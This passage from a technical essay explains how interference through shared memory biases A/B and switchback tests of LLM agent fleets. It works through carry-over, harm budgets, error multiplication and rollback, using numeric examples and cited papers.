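The test becomes less like full deployment because each version has less data. When half the fleet runs B, B's store receives half as many spoiled files as it would after a full release. If the harm depends on the number of spoiled files, B fails 2.5 times in 10,000 tasks instead of 3. Less data can also hurt one version more than the other, especially when their shares are unequal. If B's 100 agents start with an empty store while A's 9,900 share a full one, B may fail more often because it has fewer notes to consult. Brennan and colleagues mention a design that avoids the unequal sizes by comparing two equal groups and leaving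 the rest on A, outside the comparison.

Simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items compared an ordinary random split with three remedies: grouping users, separating the data, and separating both the data and the items on offer. In the worst cases, the ordinary split overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations. All three remedies reduced the bias in the reported comparisons. Grouping users reduced it least, and separating both data and items reduced it most. Grouping had wider margins of error, but unlike the other two remedies, it did not add an opposite bias from a shortage of data or items.

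Separation also takes engineering work, since the operator has to store and maintain two of everything. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* describes this as impractical for companies that run many tests in parallel.

### Switching the whole fleet back and forth

A switchback design runs one version on the whole fleet at a time and switches between versions at random. Agricultural researchers used a similar design in the 1930s and 1940s, alternating a cow's diet to compare its milk yields. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing algorithm. If only some drivers get the new prices, their behaviour affects the other drivers, so the company treats the city as one unit and changes the prices for everyone.

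This design compares the versions one after another, in random order. The operator flips a coin before each period to choose which version runs, so hard periods are equally likely to fall to either one. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and more periods reduce it.

The new problem is carry-over, where one period's version affects the outcomes of the next. Suppose spoiled files stay in use for one period after B wrote them. When the fleet switches from A to B, B starts with clean files and fails on 2 in 10,000 tasks in the first period, then on 3 in 10,000 in each later period. When the fleet switches back, A starts with the spoiled files and fails on 2 in 10,000 tasks in the first period, then on 1 in 10,000 in each later period. If a coin flip picks the version before every period, half of A's periods follow a B period and half of B's follow an A period. The average failures per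 10,000 tasks are then 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, the same as in the split fleet, although the interference now acts between periods instead of between agents.

The operator can avoid this bias by using only periods in which the fleet was already on the same version. Bojinov and colleagues work out the best schedule when carry-over has a known length. The operator flips a fair coin to choose the version about once per carry-over length, with longer blocks at the start and end. Switching more often leaves fewer usable periods, but longer blocks reduce the number of independent assignments. If carry-over lasts a day, a four-week test has 26 coin flips, compared with 10,000 assignments in a split fleet.

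*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) studies carry-over that fades exponentially but never quite ends. If the operator ignores it, the error shrinks no faster than the cube root of the test's length, so halving the error takes a test at least eight times as long, compared with four times as long without carry-over. Discarding the data from a fixed interval after each switch almost restores the faster rate.

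But Hu and Wager assume that the influence of the system's past fades over time, which rules out effects that persist or accumulate. That is reasonable for the positions of drivers in a city, but a wrong note in an agent's memory can stay there until somebody corrects it. The operator could restore a clean copy of the memory at each switch, but this would also erase legitimate work and wouldn't undo the effects on customers. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution with switchbacks when carry-over is significant, switching is expensive, or the system changes rapidly.

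A switchback is also the hardest of these designs to fit within a harm budget. Each hour with the whole fleet on B causes about 8 extra failures, so a budget of 30 would run out in less than four hours. A rare trigger that affects every agent on B would affect all 10,000 at once. The operator could instead switch a single group of agents back and forth, if that group rarely shares files with the others.

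### What interference does to a limit on harm

A cap on B's share doesn't limit harm that spreads beyond B's agents. Suppose B runs on 1% of a fleet of 10,000 agents, and one of its agents writes the wrong refund limit into a note that every agent reads. If each of A's 9,900 agents then sends one wrong refund, all of those failures occur outside the capped group, and more follow for as long as the note stays in use.

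Errors can also multiply. If each spoiled entry leads agents to write an average of $R$ more, and $R$ is below 1, one original error results in $1/(1-R)$ spoiled entries on average, including the first. The total is 2 for $R = 0.5$ and 10 for $R = 0.9$. If $R$ is 1 or more, the average total grows without limit until someone intervenes.

A release can also exceed its harm budget without the operator noticing. Under Li and colleagues' rule for phased releases, the operator estimates the harm by comparing B's units with A's. In the spoiled-files example at an even split, B causes 100 extra failures a day, 75 among its own agents and 25 among A's. The operator's estimate is only 50, because the 25 extra failures among A's agents raise the baseline. When the operator thinks the release has used up a budget of 30, the real harm is about 60.

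Withdrawing B does not remove what it wrote to shared memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes recording where each entry came from and controlling who may read it. During a rollback, an operator could use that record to find B's entries, and any that other agents derived from them, and delete or correct them.

For the cap to limit harm again, the operator has to restrict who can read B's output as well as how many agents run B. Early in a release, B's agents could write to a separate store, and someone would check each item before A's agents could read it. This makes the comparison less realistic, but it is the only one of the three remedies designed to keep B's errors from reaching everyone else.

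When A's agents can read B's files, the operator can keep some of A's agents on a clean, separate copy of the shared files and compare them with the rest. With B on half the fleet, the exposed agents fail 50% more often than the protected ones, and detecting that difference takes about 149 failures if the two groups are the same size. With B on 10%, the exposed agents fail only 10% more often, and detection takes about 2,640 failures, so the operator probably won't notice mild spread in the early stages.
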